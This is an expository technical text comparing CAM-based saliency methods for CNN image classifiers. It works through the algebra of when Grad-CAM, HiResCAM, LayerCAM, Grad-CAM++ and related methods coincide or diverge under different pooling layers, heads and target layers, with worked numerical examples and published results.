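In front of a pooling layer, all $Z$ terms are equal, so the weight is $\text{ReLU}(w_k/Z)$ and Grad-CAM+ produces the same raw map as LayerCAM. This holds for any differentiable head that starts with GAP, with $\partial h/\partial F_k$ in place of $w_k$. Two programs labelled Grad-CAM can therefore produce different maps on a ResNet, while one of them matches LayerCAM exactly.

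Grad-CAM Elementwise and LayerCAM match when no activation is negative, but they differ on EfficientNet. That network ends in SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU that can output small negative values. Cai multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured the average relative fall in EfficientNet-B0's confidence, a metric called average drop. The average drop was 30.58% for LayerCAM and 29.21% for Grad-CAM Elementwise.

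In the time-of-day network of Bin Zaqy and Bent, a negative gradient only means that the prediction would move around the clock in the opposite direction, and is not evidence against anything. One of their LayerCAM variants therefore skips the ReLU on the gradients, which makes it identical to HiResCAM and, in networks with GAP, to Grad-CAM as well. Another variant makes one LayerCAM map from the positive gradients and one from the negative gradients with their signs reversed, then takes the square root of the sum of their squares. In the three-map example, this would give a finished heatmap of 1, 0.56, 0.125 and 0.5. Opposing influences add to the heat at a position, whereas in Grad-CAM they cancel. Standard LayerCAM and standard Grad-CAM also gave different results in their deletion tests on three GAP networks, as expected from the formula.

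### Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) motivate *Grad-CAM++* with an example of three feature maps, each with 80 positions. The maps respond to parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is 1 where a map responds and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the parts that cover less area appear fainter in the heatmap. This cannot happen when the feature maps feed into a global average pooling layer, because the gradient is the same at every position in a map and Grad-CAM's weight does not depend on the area. The problem that motivated Grad-CAM++ therefore does not arise, in this form, in the networks on which the other methods coincide.

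Grad-CAM++ still gives a different map there. Its coefficient for a positive gradient is $1/(2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{p,q}A^k_{pq})$. The gradient is $w_k/Z$ and the activations of the channel sum to $ZF_k$, so their product is $w_kF_k$. Adding up $Z$ equal terms gives the channel weight

$$\gamma_k = Z\cdot\frac{1}{2 + w_kF_k}\cdot\frac{\text{ReLU}(w_k)}{Z} = \frac{\text{ReLU}(w_k)}{2 + w_kF_k}$$

The published coefficient assumes that the differentiated score is $e^y$, where $y$ is the raw class score. Every derivative of $e^y$ contains the factor $e^y$. This factor cancels in the coefficient and is the same for all channels in the channel weights, so scaling the map removes it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also assume that the second derivative of $y$ is zero, which is exactly true for GAP followed by a linear layer. The published method therefore computes exactly the formula for $\gamma_k$ on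 such a network.

The product $w_kF_k$ is the channel's contribution to the class score. When it is much smaller than 2, $\gamma_k$ is close to $w_k/2$, which is LayerCAM's weight times a constant, so the two methods give nearly the same heatmap. Grad-CAM++ damps larger contributions. A channel that adds 18 to the score adds nine times as much as a channel that adds 2, but its total in the Grad-CAM++ map is only 1.8 times as large.

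In the worked example the first channel adds 3 to the score and the third adds 1. Their weights become 2/5 and 1/3, the second channel drops out, and the finished heatmap is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.83 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right rises from 0.5 to 0.83 because the damping affects the first channel more than the third. The positions happen to rank in the same order as in Grad-CAM's heatmap, so a deletion test that uses only the ranking would give both methods the same score on this image.

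The example exaggerates the damping because it has only three channels. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last layer, and if they produce a class score of 20, the average contribution is about 0.01. Some channels contribute far more than the average, since positive and negative contributions partly cancel, but few are likely to come near 2. Cai's results on 50,000 ImageNet images fit this analysis. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 14.27% for Grad-CAM++, 14.26% for Grad-CAM Elementwise (which is the same method as LayerCAM on that network) and 13.84% for Grad-CAM. The algebra gives a reason to expect very similar maps from the first two methods, although matching scores alone would not prove it.

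### How much the Grad-CAM++ coefficients matter

Lerma and Lucas argue that the Grad-CAM++ coefficients have no sound derivation and hardly affect the result. Chattopadhyay and colleagues start by requiring the class score to equal the sum of all feature maps, each multiplied by its Grad-CAM++ weight. This gives one equation per class, with an unknown coefficient for every position in every channel. In the last layer of VGG-16, the equation has 100,352 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy it.

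To get one set of coefficients, Chattopadhyay and colleagues differentiate the equation twice and treat the coefficients as constants, although these depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides, which gives $\alpha = 2x$ instead of the correct $\alpha = x$. They add that even if the coefficients were constant, the differentiation would leave out the derivatives that involve two different activations.

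Another objection is that second derivatives remove linear terms. Adding a linear function of the activations to the score therefore leaves the derived coefficients unchanged, but the same coefficients cannot satisfy the requirement for both scores. To meet the requirement in the worked example, the weighted maps would have to sum to $e^{3.25}$, or about 25.8, but with the published coefficients they sum to about 96.

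The exponential is also an arbitrary choice. The score $e^{\lambda y}$ is equally legitimate for any positive constant $\lambda$, and Lerma and Lucas show that $\lambda$ then appears in the coefficient. With a GAP head, the channel weight becomes $\text{ReLU}(w_k)/(2 + \lambda w_kF_k)$, up to a constant factor. A very small $\lambda$ gives LayerCAM. A very large one gives each positively weighted channel a weight proportional to $1/F_k$, so the size of the class weight no longer matters. In the worked example, the top left and bottom right tie at $\lambda = 2$, and above that the bottom right is the hottest. Multiplying all the network's class scores by a constant has the same effect as changing $\lambda$, even though it leaves the ranking of the classes and the heatmaps of Grad-CAM and LayerCAM unchanged.

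Lerma and Lucas computed the Grad-CAM++ coefficients on VGG-16 for 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. Apart from outliers, the coefficients were close to 1/2, and for one sample image most were between about 0.48 and 0.53. If all of them were exactly 1/2, Grad-CAM++ would be Grad-CAM+ times a constant.

They then compared the heatmaps on the 4,219 images for which the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each image by each method's heatmap, ran the network on the result, and took the ratio of the probabilities that two methods preserved. The table shows the geometric mean of this ratio. A value above 1 favours the method named first.

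| | Gradients of the raw score | Gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of the advantage of Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM therefore comes from dropping the negative gradients, which on a logarithmic scale accounts for about 70% of the gain with raw scores and over 90% with probabilities. The claim of equivalence is convincing for probabilities, where the ratio between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ also varied little from image to image. With raw scores, the standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm was 0.41, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The two methods did about equally well on average there, but their heatmaps must have differed visibly on many individual images. The match is probably closer with probabilities because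 a confident network has very small probability gradients, which push the coefficients even closer to 1/2.

These results all come from one dataset and one network, VGG-16, which has no GAP head. Lerma and Lucas call for tests on other networks and datasets. The algebra partly makes up for these limits, because on a GAP network the coefficient depends only on $w_kF_k$ and one can calculate it for every channel.

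Lerma and Lucas also report that the coefficients are numerically unstable, with extreme values of about −1,398,000 and 559,000. This instability matters less than it seems because Grad-CAM++ multiplies the coefficient by zero when the gradient is negative. If the activations are nonnegative, the denominator can come near zero only in that case, and for a positive gradient the coefficient always lies between 0 and 1/2.

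The instability does matter for an experiment that Lerma and Lucas cite in support of their view. Chattopadhyay and colleagues removed Grad-CAM++'s restriction to positive gradients to test whether the method needs it. On VGG-16 and 2,510 images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, the average drop was 19.53% for Grad-CAM++, 28.54% for Grad-CAM and 32.43% for Grad-CAM++ without the restriction. The unrestricted version preserved more confidence than Grad-CAM on only 26% of the images.

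They conclude that positive gradients are critical. But the unrestricted version also multiplied the negative gradients it let back in by the unstable coefficients, which can inflate them or reverse their sign. With a GAP head, a channel that lowers the score by 1.9 would get 20 times the weight that a coefficient of 1/2 would give it, and a channel that lowers the score by more than 2 would count in favour of the class. Comparing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM+ is a cleaner test, because the two differ only in how they treat negative gradients, and the result also favours removing them.

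Both studies multiply the image by the heatmap, which rewards broad heatmaps because they leave more of the image visible. Removing negative contributions tends to broaden the heatmap. Chattopadhyay and colleagues anticipated this and compared heatmaps that kept the same share of pixels. Grad-CAM++ still did at least as well as Grad-CAM at every share. It did worse on another of their measures, where the masked image raised the network's confidence on 18.96% of the PASCAL images with Grad-CAM++ and 21.43% with Grad-CAM.

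The appendix to the Grad-CAM++ paper includes ResNet-50, which uses global average pooling (GAP), and the method's advantage over Grad-CAM on ImageNet almost disappears there. The average drop was 28.90% for Grad-CAM++ and 30.36% for Grad-CAM, a gap of 1.5 points, compared with almost 10 points on VGG-16. With GAP, Grad-CAM++ can differ from Grad-CAM only through the omitted negative weights and the damping. On VGG-16, the methods can also differ because the gradients vary across positions.

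### Methods that do not use gradients

For Ablation-CAM, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Classification and localization of maize leaf spot disease*, give the channel weight as $(y - y_k)/y$, where $y_k$ is the class score with channel $k$ set to zero. With GAP and a linear layer, removing the channel lowers the score by $w_kF_k$, so the map is

$$L^{\text{Ablation-CAM}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{y}\sum_k w_kF_k\,A^k_{ij}$$

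The extra factor $F_k$ makes this map differ from the shared one unless all active channels have the same mean. It gives strongly active channels more weight, whereas Grad-CAM++ gives them less. Dividing the fall in the score by the sum of the channel's activations, instead of by $y$, would remove the factor and give $w_k/Z$, which is Grad-CAM's weight. Ablation-CAM therefore differs from the shared map only because of its normalisation. Dividing by $y$ also reverses the sign of every weight when the raw class score is negative, so the heatmap then shows the evidence against the class.

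Score-CAM's weights come from running the whole network on masked images, so they also depend on the layers before the target layer, which the GAP proof does not cover. In Cai's description, a softmax converts the resulting scores into weights, so every weight is positive. In the worked example, only the second channel responds at the bottom left, so Score-CAM's raw map must be positive there, while the shared raw map is −0.25.

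Eigen-CAM cannot reduce to the shared map in general because it returns one map for all classes, while the shared map changes with the class. In the worked example, taking the first principal component of the activations without subtracting their mean weights the channels in the ratio 4:1:0. The third channel gets no weight, although it adds 1 to the class score, so the bottom right of the map is cold.

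| Finished heatmap | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, XGrad-CAM | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| LayerCAM, Grad-CAM+ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0 |

### ShapleyCAM

ShapleyCAM is Cai's own method. It corrects the gradient with second derivatives, to allow for the way in which the effect of one activation depends on the others. If $X$ is the list of all activations in the target layer and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the corrected gradient is

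$$g - \tfrac{1}{2}X^{\top}H$$

ShapleyCAM corrects the gradient with a second-derivative term, then averages the result over the positions of each channel, as Grad-CAM does with the plain gradient. When the raw class score is computed by global average pooling and a linear layer, all second derivatives are zero, so the correction disappears and ShapleyCAM returns the same map as Grad-CAM. The same happens with any head made of linear layers and ReLUs, because its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

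Cai, however, applies the method to the sum of the raw class score and the logarithm of the class probability, because each has a weakness when used alone. Raw scores can lead Grad-CAM to highlight an object of another class, and probabilities have almost no gradient when the network is certain. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the map based on the probability did not highlight the animal.

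With the combined score and a GAP head, ShapleyCAM's channel weight works out as

$$\frac{1}{Z}\left(2w_k - \bar{w}_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Cov}(s, w_k)\right)$$

$\bar{w}_k$ is again the average of the channel's weights over all classes, weighted by class probability. The last term is the covariance between the channel's weights and the class scores without their biases, $s$, with the same weighting. The weight does not depend on position, so the version of ShapleyCAM that skips the averaging gives the same map, as Cai notes. This map generally differs from CAM's, but as the probability of the chosen class approaches 1, $\bar{w}_k$ approaches $w_k$ and the covariance approaches zero, which leaves $w_k/Z$. ShapleyCAM is therefore close to the shared map when the prediction is confident and departs from it when the prediction is uncertain. Cai also ran Grad-CAM on the combined score, which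 isolates the effect of the second derivatives. On ResNet-50, the second derivatives raised a quality index from 78.64 to 78.77 out of 100.

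## How other pooling layers, heads and target layers separate the methods

Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give the same map on a standard ResNet because each channel's gradient is spatially constant. A different pooling layer or head usually makes the gradient vary across positions, and a different target layer can do the same. Two users of the same network may therefore disagree about whether the methods coincide if they choose different target layers.

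### Global max pooling

Global max pooling replaces each feature map by its largest value instead of its mean. With one linear layer after it, the class score is

$$y = \sum_k w_k \max_{i,j} A^k_{ij} + b$$

Raising an activation slightly changes this score only if that activation is the largest in its map. The gradient is therefore $w_k$ at the maximum and zero everywhere else. (If two positions tie, the software has to choose how to divide the gradient between them.)

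HiResCAM keeps one position per channel, the one with the peak. Grad-CAM averages one value of $w_k$ with $Z-1$ zeros and gets $w_k/Z$, which is exactly its weight under average pooling. XGrad-CAM's weight becomes

$$\beta_k = \frac{w_k \max_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}$$

so a channel with one sharp peak counts for more than a channel that responds evenly across the image.

In the example with three feature maps and class weights 2, −1 and 1, the peaks are 4, 2 and 4, and the score is 8 − 2 + 4 = 10. The finished heatmaps of HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, from left to right, are

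$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The methods differ at the top right, where the first channel has a response of 2. That channel peaks elsewhere, so this response could drop to zero and the score would remain 10. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM still assign it importance, but HiResCAM does not. The raw maps of HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM both sum to 10, while Grad-CAM's sums to 3.25, the score that the same weights would give with average pooling.

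LayerCAM gives the same finished heatmap as HiResCAM on this image, though their raw maps differ at the top right. Grad-CAM++ gives 0.86, 0.43, 0 and 1, so the bottom right is the hottest position.

### Pooling between the average and the maximum

Log-sum-exp pooling has a parameter $r > 0$ that moves it between the two extremes. It replaces each feature map by

$$\frac{1}{r}\log\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} e^{rA^k_{ij}}\right)$$

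and with a linear layer after it the gradient is

$$g^k_{ij} = w_k\,\frac{e^{rA^k_{ij}}}{\sum_{p,q} e^{rA^k_{pq}}}$$

This is $w_k$ times a softmax of $r$ times the activations, taken over positions. When $r$ is close to zero, every exponential is close to 1 and the gradient approaches $w_k/Z$, as with GAP. When $r$ is very large, the largest activation takes the whole gradient, as with max pooling. For small $r$ the gradient is approximately

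$$\frac{w_k}{Z}\left(1 + r\,(A^k_{ij} - F_k)\right)$$

so the gap between HiResCAM and Grad-CAM starts at zero and grows in proportion to $r$. It also grows with the contrast within each feature map, which means that a given $r$ can separate the methods clearly on one network and hardly at all on another.

Grad-CAM's map doesn't depend on $r$. The softmax values in each channel sum to 1, so the mean gradient is $w_k/Z$ for every $r$. Average, max and log-sum-exp pooling all give this mean gradient because adding a constant to every activation raises the pooled value by the same constant. Given the same feature maps and class weights, Grad-CAM therefore returns the same map for all three heads, even though the heads use the feature maps quite differently.

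Generalised-mean pooling is another family with an adjustable parameter. For nonnegative activations it computes

$$G_k = \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}(A^k_{ij})^p\right)^{1/p}$$

and the gradient with a linear layer is

$$g^k_{ij} = \frac{w_k}{Z}\left(\frac{A^k_{ij}}{G_k}\right)^{p-1}$$

At $p = 1$ the exponent is zero, so the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to GAP. As $p$ grows, the pooled value approaches the maximum. With this pooling, Grad-CAM's weights do change with $p$, because the gradients of the pooled value no longer sum to 1.

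The table applies each kind of pooling to the three-map example. The values run from top left to bottom right.

| Pooling | Grad-CAM | XGrad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.5 |
| Log-sum-exp, $r = 0.1$ | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.27, 0, 0.56 | 1, 0.19, 0, 0.52 |
| Log-sum-exp, $r = 1$ | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.30, 0, 0.78 | 1, 0, 0, 0.56 |
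| Generalised mean, $p = 3$ | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.43 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.72 | 1, 0, 0, 0.54 |
| Maximum | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 1, 0, 0, 0.5 |

HiResCAM's values can be read as shares of the class score in only some of these rows. With generalised-mean pooling at $p = 3$, its raw map sums to the class score, 6.45. With log-sum-exp pooling at $r = 1$, the map sums to about 9.6, but the score is about 7.1. The results differ because doubling every activation doubles a generalised mean but not a log-sum-exp.

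One could therefore tune how distinct the methods are by training networks at several values of $r$ or $p$. No published experiment appears to have done this or otherwise compared CAM methods across pooling layers. The closest work studies how pooling affects training. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), the original CAM paper, compares average and max pooling for locating objects, and *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) offers a hypothesis, based on the gradient, for why they differ. Max pooling sends the gradient to one location, so the network learns only from the most distinctive part of an object. Average pooling spreads the gradient evenly, so the maps should cover the whole object and some of the background.

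If it is right, a network trained with max pooling also has different feature maps from one trained with GAP. The table holds the feature maps fixed, which a real experiment could not do. To isolate the effect on the methods, an experiment would have to compare the methods with each other on each trained network, then compare the sizes of those differences across networks.

Selvaraju and colleagues changed Grad-CAM rather than the network, weighting each channel by the maximum of its gradients instead of the mean. Localisation got worse, perhaps because a maximum is more sensitive to noise. The same change would have no effect on a network with GAP, because the gradients within each channel are equal and so their maximum is also their mean.

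### One weight for every position

A head can also do without global pooling. It flattens the feature maps into one long list of activations and applies a linear layer to the list:

$$y = \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij} + b, \qquad g^k_{ij} = w^k_{ij}$$

A GAP head is the special case of a flattened head in which all the weights of a channel equal $w_k/Z$. With 512 feature maps of 7 × 7 positions, a flattened head has 25,088 weights per class, compared with 512 for a GAP head. Ordinary training does not make the 49 weights of a channel equal.

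Take a single feature map with activations and weights

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and no bias. The score is 4 − 2 = 2. The weights average to zero, so Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by zero and returns a blank heatmap for a class with a positive score. The blank is already there in the raw map, so leaving out the final ReLU would not help. HiResCAM's raw map is 4, −2, 0 and 0, and it sums to the score. XGrad-CAM weights the map by 2/6 and gives a finished heatmap of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which shows the top right as evidence for the class although it lowered the score by 2.

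For any head, the total that Grad-CAM loses or gains relative to HiResCAM is

$$\sum_{i,j} L^{\text{HiResCAM}}_{ij} - \sum_{i,j} L^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_{ij} = Z\sum_k \text{Cov}(g^k, A^k)$$

where the covariance runs over the positions of one channel. In the example it is 0.5, and multiplying by 4 positions gives the missing 2. With GAP the gradient does not vary, so the covariance is zero for every channel and every image. Grad-CAM's total is too low when a filter responds mainly where the head gives it a high weight, and too high when it responds mainly where the weight is low.

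Draelos and Carin put heads of this kind on a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 for their experiments so that the methods would not reduce to CAM.

### Several fully connected layers

VGG-16 also flattens its feature maps, but then passes them through three linear layers with ReLUs between them. PyTorch's version includes a layer called `avgpool`, which could be mistaken for GAP, but it outputs a 7 × 7 grid for each feature map instead of a single number. An answer in the forum thread *Why average pooling is called in vgg16 forward method?* explains that the feature maps for a 224 × 224 image are already 7 × 7, so the layer changes nothing there and exists to let the network accept images of other sizes. For a 448 × 448 image, it would average blocks of 2 × 2 positions, and the gradient would then be constant within each block but not between blocks.

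Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the weight matrices of the first two linear layers and $w$ the third layer's weights for the chosen class. The gradient with respect to the flattened activations is

$$g = W_1^{\top} D_1 W_2^{\top} D_2\, w$$

The diagonal entries of $D_1$ and $D_2$ are 1 for units whose ReLU is on and 0 for the rest. Every position has its own column in $W_1$, so the gradient varies over positions. It also varies from image to image, because different images switch on different units. For a given image, the head behaves like a single linear layer with the gradient as its effective weights, and HiResCAM shows each of these weights multiplied by its activation. The weights can change when a region of the image changes, so HiResCAM's guarantee does not apply.

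### Heat in regions that cannot affect the prediction

Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM can violate the dummy axiom by highlighting parts of a feature map that the head ignores. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 at the top left and 3 at the bottom left, and the head uses only the top row, with a weight of 1 at both positions in that row. Both methods give the bottom left 0.75 in the normalized heatmap, while HiResCAM gives it zero.

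Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, studied this failure in theory and in a trained network. Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling over small blocks, and a flattened head with one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights to zero for the lower half of every pooled feature map, so that the lower half of the image has almost no influence on the score. The filters and the remaining weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, as in a network before training. If the network has $V > 20$ filters, the expected value of Grad-CAM's map after the ReLU satisfies

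$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

The feature maps have $h \times w$ positions before the max pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it, and $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the length of the vector of pixel values in the patch under the filter at $(i,j)$. The bound depends on position only through that patch. A bright patch in the disconnected half therefore has the same lower bound on expected heat as an equally bright patch in the half that the network uses.

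The theorem describes an untrained network, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues name as its main limitation. The heat also depends on the final ReLU. In this random network, each channel's weight has mean zero and does not depend on the filters, so the raw map is as often negative as positive at any given position. Setting the negative values to zero makes the average positive. The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM prevents heat in a disconnected region, but it doesn't show that training produces heat there.

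They trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet for this. Its last convolutional layer produces 256 feature maps of 14 × 14 positions, and they fixed the first fully connected layer's weights at zero for the bottom nine rows. The top five rows still depend on pixels well below them, because each convolution draws on neighbouring positions. Tracing these dependencies back to the image shows that the bottom 54 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still classified reasonably well, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5% against 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

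Taimeskhanov and colleagues then built two sets of test images. Each image has one object in the unused strip and another of the same class above it. STACK-MIX combines pairs of ImageNet photographs, and STACK-GEN uses a generative model. For each heatmap, they divided the norm of the values in the strip by the norm of the whole map. The table gives the mean of this ratio times 100, with the standard deviation.

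| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

A uniform heatmap would score 49, so Eigen-CAM puts at least as much heat in the unused strip as a map with no information. Grad-CAM scores much lower, at 22.7, but the strip contains an object of the predicted class, so a user who saw it highlighted would naturally conclude that the network had used it. Apart from HiResCAM, every method in the table uses one weight for a whole feature map. The amount of heat depends somewhat on whether that weight comes from gradients, masking or deleting channels, but all three approaches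 can highlight a region the network didn't use.

HiResCAM scores zero because it multiplies by the gradient at each position, and the gradient is zero in the bottom nine rows. LayerCAM does the same, so it would also have scored zero, though it was not among the methods tested. A score of zero does not mean the explanation is perfect. The full version of the paper, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), notes that HiResCAM has another issue in this setting because its coefficients vanish in all nine rows. These nine of the 14 rows correspond to the bottom 144 pixel rows of the image, but only 54 of those pixel rows have no influence. HiResCAM leaves the other 90 dark as well, however much the network uses them.

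The same experiment is impossible with GAP, because such a head cannot ignore only part of a feature map.

### A ReLU between the target layer and the pooling

Even with a GAP head, a ReLU between the target layer and the pooling can separate the methods. Let $U^k$ be the grid before the ReLU, so that $A^k = \text{ReLU}(U^k)$, and let $U^k$ be the target layer. With one linear layer after the pooling, the gradient is

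$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial U^k_{ij}} = \begin{cases} w_k/Z & \text{if } U^k_{ij} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

HiResCAM multiplies this gradient by $U^k_{ij}$. The product is the same as when the target layer comes after the ReLU, even where $U^k_{ij}$ is negative, because it is zero there in both cases. HiResCAM's and LayerCAM's maps therefore do not change.

Grad-CAM's map changes for two reasons. The mean gradient is now $w_k/Z$ times the fraction of positions where the channel is active, so filters that respond in only a few places lose weight. Grad-CAM then multiplies this weight by the whole of $U^k$, including negative values that the ReLU would have removed and that had no effect on the score. XGrad-CAM's weight becomes

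$$\beta_k = \frac{w_k}{Z}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}(U^k_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}U^k_{ij}}$$

and its denominator can be close to zero or negative.

Suppose that every zero in the three-map example was −1 before the ReLU. The finished heatmaps are then as follows:

| Method | Target layer after the ReLU | Target layer before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.18, 0, 0.12 |
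| XGrad-CAM | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.5 | 0.69, 0, 0, 1 |
| LayerCAM | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.83 | 1, 0.44, 0, 0.22 |

The third channel is active at one position out of four, so Grad-CAM reduces its weight the most, and the bottom right falls from 0.5 to 0.12. XGrad-CAM raises the bottom right instead, making it the hottest position. If the third channel's negative values were −2 instead of −1, they would outweigh its response of 4, and its XGrad-CAM weight would change sign. The method would then count a channel that raises the score as evidence against the class.

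Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM still coincide if the only steps between the target layer and the pooling are ones like batch normalisation and 1 × 1 convolution, which treat all positions alike. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel by amounts that are fixed after training, so the gradient at its input is still the same at every position.

### Which layer the common libraries use

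On ResNets, the usual target layer is a safe choice. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the last group of layers, `layer4`, feeds directly into average pooling and then one linear layer. Each block in the group ends by adding its input to its output through a skip connection and applying a ReLU, so the output of `layer4` already includes the last ReLU. TorchCAM's examples for ResNet-18 use `layer4`. PyPI's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the documentation of the widely used grad-cam package, recommends the group's last block, `layer4[-1]`, which has the same output.

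Someone who takes "the last convolutional layer" literally will choose a different target. In ResNet-50 the last convolution is `conv3` inside the final block, and three steps separate it from the pooling: batch normalisation, the addition of the skip connection, and the ReLU. If $C^k$ is the convolution's output, $s_k$ and $t_k$ the scale and shift of the batch normalisation, and $R^k$ the values from the skip connection, then

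$$A^k = \text{ReLU}(s_kC^k + t_k + R^k)$$

The gradient at $C^k$ is $s_kw_k/Z$ where $A^k$ is positive, and zero elsewhere. HiResCAM's map also changes here, because multiplying the gradient by $C^k$ leaves out whatever came through the skip connection. The name of the block's ReLU doesn't identify a single output, because the code calls the same ReLU module at several points in the block.

In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.densenet*, the part of the network called `features` ends with a batch normalisation, and the ReLU, average pooling and linear layer come afterwards. PyPI's page recommends `features[-1]` as the target layer for DenseNet-161, which is that batch normalisation, before the ReLU. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM will not necessarily match at this layer, even though Draelos and Carin correctly list DenseNets among the GAP networks.

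The result may also depend on how the program stores activations. The ReLU in this code works in place and overwrites the batch normalisation's output in memory. A program that kept a reference to that output instead of a copy can end up with activations from after the ReLU and gradients from before it. The negative values are then gone, and XGrad-CAM agrees with HiResCAM again because the gradient is missing only where the activation is zero. Grad-CAM still multiplies each weight by the active fraction, and in the example it gives 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.25. Adding an extra ReLU to the end of `features` and using it as the target layer has the same result, because the original ReLU still comes between it and the pooling and passes no gradient where its input is zero. TorchCAM's code contains a workaround for in-place operations.

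MONAI, a medical imaging library, has its own DenseNet in which the final ReLU is a separate layer called `class_layers.relu`. Its CAM and Grad-CAM examples both use that layer, and average pooling comes next in MONAI's network code, so the identity holds there. The two libraries therefore recommend taking DenseNet activations from opposite sides of the ReLU, and studies that follow them can reach opposite conclusions about whether the methods agree.

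Even with MONAI's choice of layer, its CAM and Grad-CAM return different final heatmaps. Only the Grad-CAM code applies a ReLU to the map before rescaling it from its smallest to its largest value, which both methods do. For the raw map in the worked example, Grad-CAM gives 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.5, and CAM gives 1, 0.33, 0 and 0.56. MONAI also inverts the scale by default, so that the hottest position has the value 0. The positions rank in the same order under both methods, and the values differ only because of post-processing.

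On VGG, `features[-1]` is a max-pooling layer, which takes the maximum of each 2 × 2 block. It follows the last convolution and its ReLU, as the layer listing in a PyTorch forum thread, *GradCam implementation error with vgg16*, shows. The layer that the grad-cam package recommends for VGG therefore gives a 7 × 7 grid, while Selvaraju and colleagues used 14 × 14 feature maps. Before the pooling, only the largest activation in each block receives a gradient, but the sum of a channel's gradients is the same as after it. Grad-CAM's weights therefore differ only by a factor of 4 between the two layers, and the method combines the channels in nearly the same way on the finer grid. HiResCAM instead splits each value of the 7 × 7 map across the four positions in its block. Each channel contributes at only one of these positions, and the four sum to the original value.

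### Earlier layers

The gradient varies even more at layers further from the head, and convolutions can cause this as well as ReLUs. If a 3 × 3 convolution with padded edges and no ReLU sits between the target layer and the pooling, an activation in the interior feeds nine positions of the convolution's output, one on an edge six, and one in a corner four. The gradient is the sum of a different set of filter weights in each case, so it differs between the interior, the edges and the corners.

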